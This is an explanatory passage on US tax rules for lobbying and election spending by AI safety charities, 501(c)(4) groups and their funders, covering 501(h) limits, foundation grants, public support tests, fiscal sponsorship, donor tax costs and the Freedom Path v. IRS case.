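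A charity of that size might be able to spend more on lobbying without the election. If a court followed *Seasongood*, the institute could perhaps spend close to 5 percent of its budget, or $2.3 million, on lobbying. But it would risk its exemption on a 1955 decision that other courts need not follow, and it would have to count volunteers' time. Splitting into several charities under common control wouldn't multiply the cap, because the tax code generally applies the limits to an affiliated group as a whole. A large charity that wants to lobby heavily usually sets up a 501(c)(4) to do it.

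### Direct and grassroots lobbying

The election also brings clearer definitions, set out in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A communication is direct lobbying if it goes to a legislator or a legislator's staff, refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to an executive official can also count if the official may help shape the legislation and the message's main purpose is to influence it, so asking a governor to sign an AI bill is lobbying.

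Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public. It too must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it, but it must also encourage people to act. A charity does that if it tells readers to contact a legislator, gives a legislator's phone number or address, or supplies a petition or postcard. It also does so if it identifies a legislator who will vote on the bill and says that the legislator opposes it, is undecided, sits on the relevant committee or represents the reader. Naming the bill's main sponsor just to identify the bill doesn't count.

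A communication is grassroots lobbying only if all the elements are present. If a charity's newsletter article says Congress should pass a particular AI bill but contains no call to action, it isn't grassroots lobbying, and its cost doesn't count toward either limit. Under the default test, however, advocating the passage of legislation can count as lobbying even without a call to action.

"Specific legislation" covers more than bills already before a legislature. If a charity in Ohio urges its readers to ask their legislators for a law like California's, it is lobbying even if nobody has introduced such a bill there. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent becomes legislation when the President's representative begins to negotiate it. A charity can therefore call for a future treaty on AI without lobbying, but asking senators to support a particular treaty is lobbying once talks have begun.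 The definition also covers Senate votes on nominees, so a mailing that asks people to write to senators about a cabinet nominee is grassroots lobbying, not campaign intervention.

### How these rules apply to AI policy work

Suppose an AI safety charity has made the election and a congressional committee is considering a bill to license the most powerful models. If the committee asks the charity in writing for technical advice, the charity's testimony in reply isn't lobbying. If the charity volunteers to testify against the bill, that is direct lobbying, although press coverage of the testimony doesn't make it grassroots lobbying. An informal request from one senator's aide doesn't meet the exception for technical advice, so a reply that takes a view on the bill is direct lobbying unless another exception applies.

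The most useful exception for research groups is for nonpartisan analysis, which can still take a position. A study may conclude that Congress should pass the licensing bill, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A fact sheet that gives only the evidence for licensing doesn't qualify. The charity must also make the study available to people on both sides of the issue. The study may name undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exception if it tells readers to write to them.

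If a charity uses a report in a later lobbying campaign, the cost of producing the report can count as lobbying. Suppose the charity spends $60,000 on a balanced report intended mainly for a lobbying campaign, keeps copies at its office, and two months later mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact Congress. The whole cost of the report then counts as grassroots lobbying. If the charity had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, as research groups normally do, only the cost of the mailing and the letter would count. In any case, the charity can leave out research costs paid more than six months before it first used the report with a call to action.

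Comments on an agency's proposed rule aren't lobbying, because agencies are not legislatures. The charity could send the Commerce Department a complete draft of a rule on exports of AI chips without using any of its lobbying limit. It could also ask a member of Congress to write to the department about the rule. But asking the department's officials to support a bill would be lobbying.

An open letter urging senators to vote for the licensing bill is direct lobbying if the charity sends it to the Senate. If the charity also asks the public to sign the letter, it is circulating a petition, and the money it spends collecting signatures counts as grassroots lobbying. The signers' unpaid time doesn't count. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk was different because it mentioned no legislation.

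An advertisement against federal preemption of state AI laws may or may not count as grassroots lobbying, depending on its wording and timing. "Call your senator and stop the preemption bill" counts, while "Keep our state's AI protections," with no mention of a bill and no call to action, normally doesn't. But a special rule applies to paid advertisements on television, radio and billboards and in general-circulation newspapers and magazines. The IRS presumes that such an advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it runs within two weeks before a full committee or the whole chamber votes on a highly publicized bill, expresses a view on the bill's general subject, and either refers to the bill or asks people to contact legislators about the subject. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of the legislative calendar, or that the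 timing was unrelated to the vote.

The definition of mass media does not mention the internet, so the presumption probably wouldn't apply to an online version of the advertisement. If the state laws were threatened by an agency regulation instead of a bill, opposing it wouldn't be lobbying. Whatever the lobbying rules allow, an advertisement that criticizes a legislator running for re-election still has to pass the separate test for campaign intervention.

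Two other exceptions matter less often. A charity may discuss broad problems, such as the effect of AI on jobs, even while Congress is considering bills on them, as long as it doesn't address the merits of a specific proposal or urge people to contact officials. It may also lobby legislators directly in "self-defense" on matters that could affect its own existence, powers or tax status. It could probably use this exception to urge Congress to pass the Free Speech Fairness Act, which would let charities make some statements about candidates. An AI safety bill wouldn't qualify merely because it is central to the charity's mission.

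### Ballot measures

In many states, citizens can vote directly on proposed laws. If a state's November ballot includes an initiative requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, an AI charity may campaign for it with slogans like "Vote Yes," even though the charity cannot support a candidate on the same ballot.

The ban on campaign intervention applies only to campaigns for or against people seeking office. Tax law treats a ballot measure as proposed legislation, so a charity that supports or opposes one is lobbying.

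For an electing charity, lobbying voters on a ballot measure counts as direct lobbying, even through television advertisements aimed at millions of people. The regulations treat the voters as the legislature because they decide whether to pass the law. *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021), Alliance for Justice's guide for advocacy groups, gives the same explanation. This treatment applies only to communications with people in the state or locality that will vote. In one of the Treasury's examples, a bumper sticker, a billboard and a 30-second television advertisement against a ballot proposition are all direct lobbying.

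The classification greatly affects how much a charity can spend on advertisements. The charity with $4 million of exempt-purpose spending may spend its entire $350,000 limit on advertisements for the AI initiative if it does no other lobbying that year. If the state legislature were considering the same proposal as a bill, the charity could spend only $87,500 on advertisements asking the public to call their legislators.

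A proposal that needs signatures to reach the ballot becomes specific legislation when supporters first circulate the petition, so a charity must count its spending on the signature drive as well as on the later campaign toward its lobbying limit. Under the exception for nonpartisan research, it may still publish a balanced analysis of the measure without counting that spending toward the limit.

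A charity campaigning on a ballot measure must keep that work separate from candidates who have taken sides on the measure. An advertisement that says "Vote Yes on safety testing" is lobbying. If the ad adds that one candidate for governor supports the measure and her opponent doesn't, the IRS could treat it as campaign intervention. State election law also applies, and a charity that spends enough on a ballot campaign may have to register, report its spending and, in some states, name its donors.

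### What happens when a charity exceeds the limits

An electing charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess. If the charity with a $350,000 limit spends $500,000 on direct lobbying, it owes $37,500. A charity can also owe the tax for exceeding only its grassroots limit. If the same charity spends $200,000 on lobbying, including $150,000 on grassroots lobbying, it is under the overall limit but $62,500 over the grassroots limit, so it owes $15,625. A charity that exceeds both limits pays the tax on the larger excess.

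The charity loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending is normally more than 150 percent of either the overall limit or the grassroots limit. The IRS generally adds up the charity's lobbying spending for the current year and the three years before it, and compares the total with the sum of the limits for those years. If the charity's grassroots limit stays at $87,500 and its overall limit at $350,000, it keeps its exemption as long as it spends no more than $2.1 million on lobbying over the four years, including no more than $525,000 on grassroots lobbying.

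Because lobbying spending is averaged over four years, a charity can spend far more in one year than in the others. It could spend $800,000 on direct lobbying in the year of a decisive vote on AI and $350,000 in each of the other three, for a total of $1.85 million. It would owe $112,500 in tax for the $800,000 year but keep its exemption. A charity that spent $550,000 every year would owe less tax in any one year but eventually lose its exemption, because its four-year total would be $2.2 million. After losing its exemption, it could not become a 501(c)(4), because Section 504 applies to excessive lobbying as well as to campaigning.

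### What AI safety charities report

Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990, an annual IRS return that the public can inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity founded in 2000 that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, has made the 501(h) election. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists $56,933 of lobbying in 2024, about 12 percent of the $475,435 limit that year. In an earlier year, apparently 2023, MIRI spent $232,701, about 54 percent of its $427,858 limit.

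MIRI reported no grassroots lobbying in either year, although public outreach is one of its main programs. Its staff explained the risks of AI in media interviews in 2024, and its researchers published papers on how to verify international agreements about AI. Such work counts as grassroots lobbying only if it reflects a view on specific legislation and encourages the public to act. A charity can therefore spend heavily on changing opinions about AI while reporting very little lobbying.

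The Future of Life Institute spent far more on communications. Its accounts list $5.8 million for marketing and communications in 2025 but have no separate line for lobbying. If it had made the election, it could have spent at most $250,000 that year on grassroots lobbying without owing tax. congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total in the institute's federal lobbying filings at about $450,000 through March 2026. That figure isn't comparable with MIRI's, because federal lobbying disclosure law covers some contacts with executive agencies that the tax rules leave out, and omits state and grassroots lobbying. Even if the institute had spent it all in one year, the total would have been less than half of the $1 million cap.

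## What may foundation grants and individual donors pay for?

Even when a charity stays within its lobbying limits, what a gift may pay for depends on whether it comes from a private foundation, a donor-advised fund or the donor personally. This matters for AI safety groups because they get much of their money from a few wealthy people and their foundations.

### The tax on foundation lobbying

Section 4945 of the tax code penalizes private foundations for several kinds of "taxable expenditure." The IRS manual chapter *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999) lists lobbying, election work, grants to individuals without IRS approval, poorly supervised grants to groups other than public charities, and spending on noncharitable purposes. According to PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, a foundation owes 20 percent of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the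 spending can owe 5 percent. If the foundation doesn't correct the violation in time, it owes another 100 percent.

A foundation that spends $100,000 on advertisements asking people to call their senators about an AI bill owes $20,000 in tax, and a director who knowingly approved the spending can owe $5,000. If the foundation fails to correct the violation, it owes another $100,000. An electing public charity could run the same advertisements without owing tax if they fit within its limit on grassroots lobbying.

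The tax on election work applies in addition to the campaign ban on every 501(c)(3). The tax also covers voter registration, with an exception for nonpartisan drives by charities that operate in at least five states and meet several other conditions. The IRS (2004) explained in a nonbinding information letter that the restriction on voter registration doesn't extend to nonpartisan voter education, candidate forums or get-out-the-vote work.

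Foundations can influence policy in ways that don't count as lobbying, such as pressing agencies for stricter rules or publishing a balanced study that recommends a particular AI bill.

### Two safe ways to fund a charity that lobbies

A foundation may support a public charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. Earmarking requires an agreement, written or oral, that the charity will use the grant to lobby. If a program officer and a charity's director agree by phone that a grant will pay for a campaign against a preemption bill, the foundation has earmarked the grant, regardless of the wording of the grant letter.

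The simplest safe option for a foundation is a general-support grant, which the charity may use for any of its work. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it lobbies on mental health law and later spends the grant on that lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on the grant because it never agreed to pay for lobbying, but the charity must count the spending toward its own lobbying limit.

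The other option is a grant for a specific project that includes some lobbying. The foundation must not earmark any of the grant for lobbying, and its grants to the project for the year must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget.

Suppose an AI charity plans a $500,000 project on licensing the most powerful models, with $400,000 for research and public education and $100,000 for lobbying. A foundation may safely give the project up to $400,000. If it gives $450,000, the extra $50,000 is a taxable expenditure, and the foundation owes $10,000 in tax on it.

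This limit applies to each foundation separately. According to the IRS letter, a foundation does not have to consider who else is funding the project. Two foundations could therefore give $250,000 each and cover the whole project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

A foundation may rely on a charity's budget unless the foundation has reason to doubt it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a charity with a three-year project budgeted at $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying. A foundation promises $40,000 a year. In the first year, the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying instead of $50,000. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment, because it had no reason to distrust the budget. But if the foundation learns of the overspending, pays another $40,000 anyway, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying,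 only $10,000 of the second payment is untaxed. The other $30,000 is a taxable expenditure, and the 20 percent tax on it is $6,000.

For a grant covering several years, a foundation may count what it actually pays each year or divide the total equally among the years. Equal division lets it pay more at the start. In another example from the regulation, a project spends $200,000 a year and plans to do most of its lobbying in the third year, when only $100,000 of its budget is for other work. The foundation pays $200,000 in the first year and $50,000 in each of the next two. The first payment is larger than that year's non-lobbying budget of $190,000, but dividing the $300,000 total equally gives $100,000 a year, which is within the non-lobbying budget for all three years.

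Many foundations nonetheless forbid their grantees to lobby with project grants. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) attributes this to a fear that the IRS would consider the grant earmarked for lobbying. Its *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls a ban on lobbying in the grant agreement "unnecessarily restrictive." A charity that accepts such terms can lobby only with other money. If all its grants are restricted, it could be unable to pay for a single meeting with a senator's staff even when it is well below its 501(h) limit.

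### Foundation grants to a 501(c)(4)

A foundation may also fund a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work. According to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity* (2024), the grant can pay for anything a public charity may do except lobbying and voter registration. A foundation could pay for a 501(c)(4)'s technical report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, but not for its campaign to pass a bill on such attacks.

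The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility," which means supervising how the group uses the money. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the steps:

1. Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the group's history, managers and practices.
2. An officer of the group signs an agreement to repay any misused money, report every year, keep records open to the foundation, and spend none of the grant on lobbying, elections or voter registration drives.
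3. The foundation collects the group's reports and describes the grant on its own annual return, Form 990-PF.

The group must also keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations*.

The grant becomes taxable if the foundation fails to monitor the spending, collect reports or report to the IRS, even if the group spent the money properly. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS held that a foundation had not met the reporting requirement because it left a grant off its original return, even though it later filed a corrected one. If the group misuses the money, a foundation that met all three requirements can still avoid the tax by making reasonable efforts to recover the funds and withholding further payments.

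A foundation's research grant to a 501(c)(4) may still indirectly help the group lobby. If the group had planned to spend $200,000 of its own money on a report and a foundation pays for it instead, the group can spend that $200,000 on lobbying, because the signed agreement covers only the foundation's money. But the paperwork makes it easier for foundations to fund a charity, and *Practitioner Perspectives on Using 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying* (Fei and Gorovitz, 2019) lists reliance on foundation support among the reasons to lobby through a charity.

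### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsoring organization. The donor takes a deduction when the money goes in and recommends grants later, but the sponsor owns the money and makes the final decision. Because the sponsor is a 501(c)(3), it can't give the money to a candidate or a super PAC.

Section 4966 of the tax code also taxes a payment from a donor-advised fund if it goes to an individual, serves a noncharitable purpose, or goes to an organization without expenditure responsibility (U.S. Code, 2014). Grants to most public charities are exempt. A donor-advised fund can therefore support a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work if the fund's sponsor takes expenditure responsibility, which means supervising how the grant is spent. The sponsor owes 20 percent of a taxable payment, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5 percent, up to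 $10,000.

The lobbying rules for donor-advised funds are looser than those for private foundations, because Section 4945 doesn't apply to sponsors that are public charities. The IRS said in its 2004 letter that a community foundation may even earmark a grant to another public charity for lobbying, if it counts the grant toward its own lobbying limit. Community foundations often sponsor donor-advised funds, but the letter came before Congress created the Section 4966 tax in 2006.

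The Treasury proposed detailed rules in November 2023 for the tax on certain distributions from donor-advised funds. United Philanthropy Forum (2024) asked it to clarify that payments for lobbying are not automatically taxable. According to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*, the Treasury had not finalized the rules by May 2026. A cautious fund sponsor may prefer to make general-support grants until the rules are final.

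### The public support test

A charity can also lose its ability to lobby if too much of its money comes from one source, because it may then be classified as a private foundation. Most grant-funded charities avoid that status by passing a public support test, which requires at least a third of their support over five years to come from the general public or government.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support for the five years. Gifts from the donor's close relatives and from companies they control count as the donor's own. The charity must still include every gift in full in its total support, so a very large gift raises the total while adding little to public support.

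Suppose an AI safety charity receives $10 million over five years, so that the cap is $200,000 per donor:

| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $8,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Two unrelated donors, $500,000 each | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Several hundred small donors | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,000,000** | **$1,600,000 (16%)** |

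The charity's 16 percent public support is well below one-third but above the 10 percent minimum, so it can still qualify if the IRS considers it publicly supported on all the facts and circumstances. It must keep trying to attract new public or government support. A board that represents the public and published research that universities or the public widely use also help. The charity would have a reasonable case if it ran a serious fundraising program and didn't fill its board with the foundation's staff.

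Now suppose the small donors gave only $200,000 and the two large donors gave $900,000 each. The total is still $10 million, but public support falls to $800,000, or 8 percent, so the charity fails both versions of the test. A charity with only large donors would need at least 17 unrelated ones to reach a third, because each counts for no more than 2 percent of total support.

The cap does not apply to grants from government or from other publicly supported charities, which count in full unless the original donor earmarked them for the charity. A charity may also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, but the gift must be unexpectedly large, come from a disinterested party and result from the charity's appeal to the public. A grant that is renewed every year is unlikely to qualify. A separate public support test, described in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*,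 also counts income from a charity's own activities, but it helps a museum that sells tickets more than a research group that relies on grants.

A charity whose only donor gives directly is a private foundation, but if the same donor gives through a donor-advised fund, the charity is a public charity, as Adler & Colvin's *IRS Provides Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds* (2017) explains. This is because the grant legally comes from the fund's sponsor, which is publicly supported. If the $8 million in the table had come through such a fund, the charity's public support would be 94 percent.

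In 2017, the IRS proposed closing this gap by treating the person behind the fund as the donor. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2024-2025 Priority Guidance Plan* shows the subject still on the government's agenda that year. The blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan*, which covers the projects of most interest to nonprofits, no longer lists it. A charity that depends on the current treatment would be wise to have another source of support in case it changes.

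### How a failed test ends a charity's lobbying

A charity doesn't become a private foundation by failing the public support test once. If it passes the test for the five years ending in 2025, it remains a public charity for both 2025 and 2026. If it then fails both versions of the test for the five-year periods ending in 2026 and 2027, it must file a private foundation's return for 2027 and may owe tax on its investment income for that year. From 2028 it is a private foundation for all purposes, including Section 4945.

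A charity with $4 million of exempt-purpose spending could spend $350,000 on direct lobbying in 2026 under the 501(h) election without owing tax. In 2028 it can't use that election, so the same lobbying would cost it $70,000 in tax, and another $350,000 if it failed to correct the violation. It could still publish balanced research and comment on agency rules, but in practice it would have to stop lobbying.

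The charity might also find it harder to raise money, because other private foundations would generally have to supervise their grants to it and require it to agree not to spend them on lobbying. It could start a 501(c)(4) for its lobbying, but the grants that caused the problem couldn't pay for that lobbying either.

A new charity counts as publicly supported for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to attract enough public support. Many AI safety groups are young and start with one or two large grants, so this rule matters to them. But the grants a charity receives in its third year will still count when it has to pass the public support test in its sixth.

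### A field with few funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures' Form 990-PF shows that it files as a private foundation, so it must follow Section 4945 when it pays for a grant, even if Coefficient Giving's staff chose the grantee.

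The Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its website that it "is not a grantmaking entity" and only publishes recommendations. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is funding its 2026 round, which it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. A charity that receives a recommendation needs to know who will legally make the payment, because that determines which rules apply. If Tallinn pays personally, the 2 percent cap applies but Section 4945 doesn't. If a private foundation pays, both apply. If the payment comes from a donor-advised fund, it normally counts in full as public support.

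Suppose a charity gets 95 percent of its support from Good Ventures and Tallinn's personal gifts. Together, these count as at most 4 percent public support, so even if all the rest comes from small donors, the charity has only 9 percent and fails. If the two funders provide 90 percent, the charity can reach 14 percent and may qualify on the facts and circumstances. At this level, whether the charity may lobby can depend on a modest number of small donors.

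Funders can help by limiting their share of a group's budget. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have capped their funding of GiveWell's operating expenses at 20 percent. A young AI safety group would struggle under such a cap because few other donors are interested in its work. It might do better to ask its main funder for unrestricted support and raise small gifts early.

Individual donors matter most to 501(c)(4) groups, because foundations can't pay for their lobbying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that whether a group does research or advocacy matters more than whether it is a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4), since charities such as MIRI do advocacy too. The post's writer agrees, but still finds the legal distinction a useful shorthand for donors because it indicates "who else will fund this." The tax rules support both views,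 since a charity can do a great deal of public advocacy with foundation money, but a group that mainly wants to pass bills needs donors who will give without a deduction.

### Fiscal sponsorship

A new AI safety project can work under an existing charity, called a fiscal sponsor, instead of forming its own. The sponsor receives tax-deductible gifts for the project and usually handles its accounts. In the most common arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, and its staff are the sponsor's employees.

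The sponsor is therefore responsible for what the project does. If the project's newsletter endorses a legislator who wrote an AI bill, the sponsor has broken the campaign ban. It could lose its exemption, which would also hurt the unrelated projects it sponsors.

The project's lobbying also counts toward the sponsor's limit. Suppose an electing sponsor has 30 projects and $20 million of exempt-purpose spending, which gives it a limit of $1 million. If its AI project spends $700,000 on direct lobbying, the other 29 projects share the remaining $300,000. A sponsor may set a lower limit for each project or require approval for any contact with legislators. A foundation can make a project grant to a sponsored project, but it must base the grant on the project's non-lobbying budget, as it would for any other charity project.

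In another arrangement, the project belongs to a separate organization and the sponsor makes grants to it. The sponsor is responsible for making sure its grants are used for charitable purposes. It isn't automatically responsible for an endorsement that the organization pays for with its own money, but the sponsor would risk its tax exemption if it helped plan the endorsement or let its grant pay for it.

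On April 23, 2026, the Treasury Department announced that the IRS plans to revise Form 990 to require more disclosure about fiscal sponsorship and about government grants and contracts. *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* calls fiscal sponsorship longstanding and lawful, but cites concerns in Congress that some arrangements hide who runs a project and who controls its money. The announcement doesn't change who is liable for a project's political activity.

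Bloomberg Government's *IRS to Revise Tax-Exempt Form Amid Nonprofit Crackdown* (2026) describes the plan to revise Form 990 as part of a wider Trump administration campaign against nonprofits, which includes investigations of groups the administration suspects of funding political violence. The Treasury said it would publish proposed rules and take comments before changing the form. Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026) describes the timing as hard to predict. Sponsors of AI projects may eventually have to report details that now appear only in private contracts, such as who controls a project's funds.

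### What a gift costs an individual donor

Section 4945 doesn't apply to individuals. They may give to a charity, a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC, but the tax treatment differs greatly, especially for donors who own shares that have risen in value, as many early employees of AI companies do.

Suppose an employee holds shares worth $1 million that cost her $50,000, and she has owned them for more than a year. If she sold them, she could owe federal tax of up to 23.8 percent on the $950,000 gain, or about $226,000. She could instead give the shares away:

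| | Public charity | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-tax deduction | Market value of the shares, within annual limits | None | None |
| Tax on the donor's gain | None | None | Up to about $226,000 |
| Gift tax | None | None | None |
| Estate tax if she leaves the shares in her will | Bequest is deductible | Bequest is not deductible | Bequest is not deductible |

The super PAC is the most expensive choice because Section 84 of the tax code treats a gift of appreciated property, such as shares, to a political organization as a sale. The donor owes tax on the gain even though she receives no money. Section 84 does not apply to gifts to a 501(c)(4), which can usually sell the shares without paying tax. But if the 501(c)(4) also spends money on elections, it may owe tax on some of its investment income, including the gain on the shares.

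Compared with selling the shares and keeping the proceeds, giving $1 million to the super PAC costs her the full $1 million. Giving it to the 501(c)(4) costs about $774,000, the amount she would have kept after tax. Giving it to the charity could cost as little as $424,000, because a deduction worth up to 35 percent would save her another $350,000. These figures leave out state taxes and assume she can use nearly all of the deduction. She can generally deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30 percent of her income each year, though she can carry the rest forward for five years. Since 2026, donors who itemize can also deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income.

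The exemption from gift tax is valuable to the largest donors. A donor who has used up her lifetime exemption ($15 million in 2026) normally owes 40 percent tax on further large gifts to other people, but she owes nothing on gifts to any of the three kinds of group. The Joint Committee on Taxation notes, however, that gifts to groups other than charities generally don't qualify for the estate-tax deduction. A wealthy donor therefore does better to support a 501(c)(4) during her lifetime than in her will.

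A donor who gives shares in a company that isn't publicly traded may need the company's permission to transfer them, and she generally needs an appraisal to deduct more than $10,000. She can deduct the shares' full value if she gives them to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, but usually only what she paid for them if she gives them to a private foundation. If she gives them after a buyer is firmly committed to purchasing them, the IRS may treat her as the seller and tax her on the gain.

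## How much election work can a 501(c)(4) do?

A 501(c)(4) may spend its entire budget on lobbying, but election work must not become its primary activity. Neither Congress nor the IRS has set a binding number for that limit. Lawyers quote ceilings ranging from 10 to 49 percent of a group's activity, and two recent court decisions have made the limit harder to determine. One judge found the IRS's standards too vague to apply to a particular group, while an appeals court adopted a much stricter test.

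### How "exclusively" became "primarily"

Section 501(c)(4) covers groups "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare" and does not mention campaigns. The Treasury's 1959 regulation mentions them, but its provisions are hard to reconcile. It treats a group as operating "exclusively" for social welfare if the group is "primarily engaged" in promoting the common good, yet it does not count campaign intervention as promoting social welfare.

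In *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a suit by a conservative advocacy group, Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced how the IRS had interpreted the regulation governing 501(c)(4) groups. She thought the most natural reading was a complete ban on campaign work, but the IRS chose a looser one. In 1967 it ruled that a group could not qualify as a 501(c)(4) if its primary activity was rating candidates, which implied that a smaller amount was acceptable. In 1981 it stated that a 501(c)(4) may do some campaign work as long as it remains primarily engaged in social welfare. It relied partly on a 1974 Senate committee report, which observed that such groups could already take part in campaigns if they paid a tax on the spending.

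The agency's own lawyers had doubts early on. In a 1962 memorandum, they asked for a policy decision on whether the statute or the regulation should control, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which the center filed with another ethics group in the same case.

If "primarily" means more than half, a group may devote just under half of its spending to elections. IRS Commissioner John Koskinen endorsed a figure of 49 percent in 2015. A lower ceiling of 40 percent comes from a faster review that the IRS offered some applicants in 2013 if they promised to keep their campaign work within set percentages. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, write that IRS guidance and past practice suggest a ceiling of 40 percent of annual spending. Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* reports that some advisers prefer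 30 percent, and Covington's *Tax Exemption and Constitutional Vagueness* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 49 percent. A lower ceiling gives a group some protection if the IRS decides that advertisements the group considered educational were about an election.

Lobbying doesn't count against this limit. The regulation lets a group qualify as a 501(c)(4) even if it lobbies too much to be a charity. ARI's spending to promote an AI bill counts as social welfare work, which helps ARI stay within whatever limit applies to election work.

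### Which advertisements count as election work

An advertisement that explicitly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate always counts as election work. For other advertisements about policy, the IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances under Revenue Ruling 2004-6. The IRS wrote that ruling to decide which spending is subject to a tax on nonprofits' election work, but also uses it to decide whether a group qualifies as a 501(c)(4).

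Six factors suggest that an advertisement is election work:

- it identifies a candidate;
- it runs during an election campaign;
- it targets voters in a particular election;
- it gives the candidate's position on the issue;
- someone has presented that position, in the advertisement or elsewhere, as a difference between the candidates;
- it does not belong to a continuing series of similar advertisements by the group.

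An advertisement is less likely to count as election activity if any of these factors is absent. The same is true if it names specific legislation, or another event outside the group's control, that the group hopes to influence, and if it runs at the time of that event. It also helps if the advertisement presents the candidate only as an official who can act on the matter, or names the candidate only in a list of the bill's main sponsors. These factors are close to the ones the IRS uses for charities, but they put more emphasis on who sees the advertisement and what the official could do about the issue.

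The ruling includes two hypothetical cases about the death penalty. In the first, a group regularly runs television advertisements before executions. One of these airs shortly before an election, notes that the governor supports the death penalty, and asks viewers to demand that he stop an imminent execution. The IRS treats it as issue advocacy. In the second, a group runs its first such advertisement shortly before an election, when no execution is scheduled, and asks viewers to demand a moratorium from the governor. The IRS treats that one as election work. Asking viewers to contact an official therefore does not by itself make an advertisement issue advocacy.

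### Two advertisements from 2026

Advertisements that praise a candidate can be election work as easily as those that criticize one. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat whose House seat was on the ballot in 2026, and asked people to call him. Another featured Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on child safety while she was running for governor of Tennessee.

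| Factor | Gottheimer advertisement | Blackburn advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a candidate | Yes | Yes, for governor |
| Runs during a campaign | Yes, and this weighs more heavily close to a vote | Yes, likewise |
| Targets voters in that election | Yes, if it ran mainly in his district | Yes, if it ran mainly in Tennessee |
| Gives the candidate's position | Yes, if it praised his stance on AI | Yes, through her record |
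| The position is an issue in the race | Depends on what the candidates and outside groups had said | Depends likewise |
| Belongs to a continuing series | Doubtful, since the group began only in late 2025 | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Tied to a bill or other event | Depends on what callers were to ask for | Only if a decision on child safety was near |
| Presents the candidate only as an official who can act | Plausible, because of the request to call | Weak, unless it asked her to do something |

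The Gottheimer advertisement could count as either lobbying or election activity. If the group wanted callers to ask for his vote on a pending AI bill, it would look much like lobbying, and showing it mainly in his district would make sense because members of Congress pay most attention to their constituents. If callers were only supposed to thank him, the advertisement would resemble the second death penalty case, in which there was no immediate decision to influence.

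The Blackburn advertisement looks more like election work. It described her achievements and asked nothing of her while Tennesseans were choosing a governor, so it would have been most useful to people deciding how to vote. The group could argue that it was building support for legislation, because Blackburn was a senator and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act and could still act on child safety in Congress. That argument would be stronger if the group had run similar advertisements about senators who weren't running for office.

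A 501(c)(4) could legally run either advertisement, even if the IRS classified it as election work. The cost would count toward the group's federal tax limit on such work. The Blackburn advertisement could count toward that limit without being a federal campaign expense, because the FEC regulates only federal races.

### *Freedom Path v. IRS*

Freedom Path applied for 501(c)(4) status in January 2011. According to Campaign Legal Center, the group told the IRS that it would not spend money to influence elections. In 2012 it directly spent roughly $930,000, much of it on advertisements and mailings connected with Senator Orrin Hatch's re-election campaign in Utah.

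The IRS first calculated that about 60 percent of this spending was campaign intervention. An IRS appeals officer later put the share at 52 percent, and the agency issued its final denial in 2020. The IRS estimated in 2013 that only about 30 percent had paid for explicit appeals to elect or defeat a candidate. Campaign Legal Center, drawing on the government's court filings, puts that figure at 39 percent and says that 84 percent went to advertisements and mailings that supported Hatch or opposed his challenger. Under a 49 percent ceiling, Freedom Path would qualify if only explicit appeals counted, but not under the appeals officer's figure of 52 percent.

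On September 30, 2025, Cobb held that the regulation and the revenue ruling were unconstitutionally vague as the IRS had applied them to Freedom Path. The group couldn't tell how much campaign work was too much, and Cobb wrote that "the IRS cannot even agree with itself on the answer." The IRS had denied the group's application because campaign work was the group's primary activity, but argued in court that anything more than an insubstantial amount was disqualifying.

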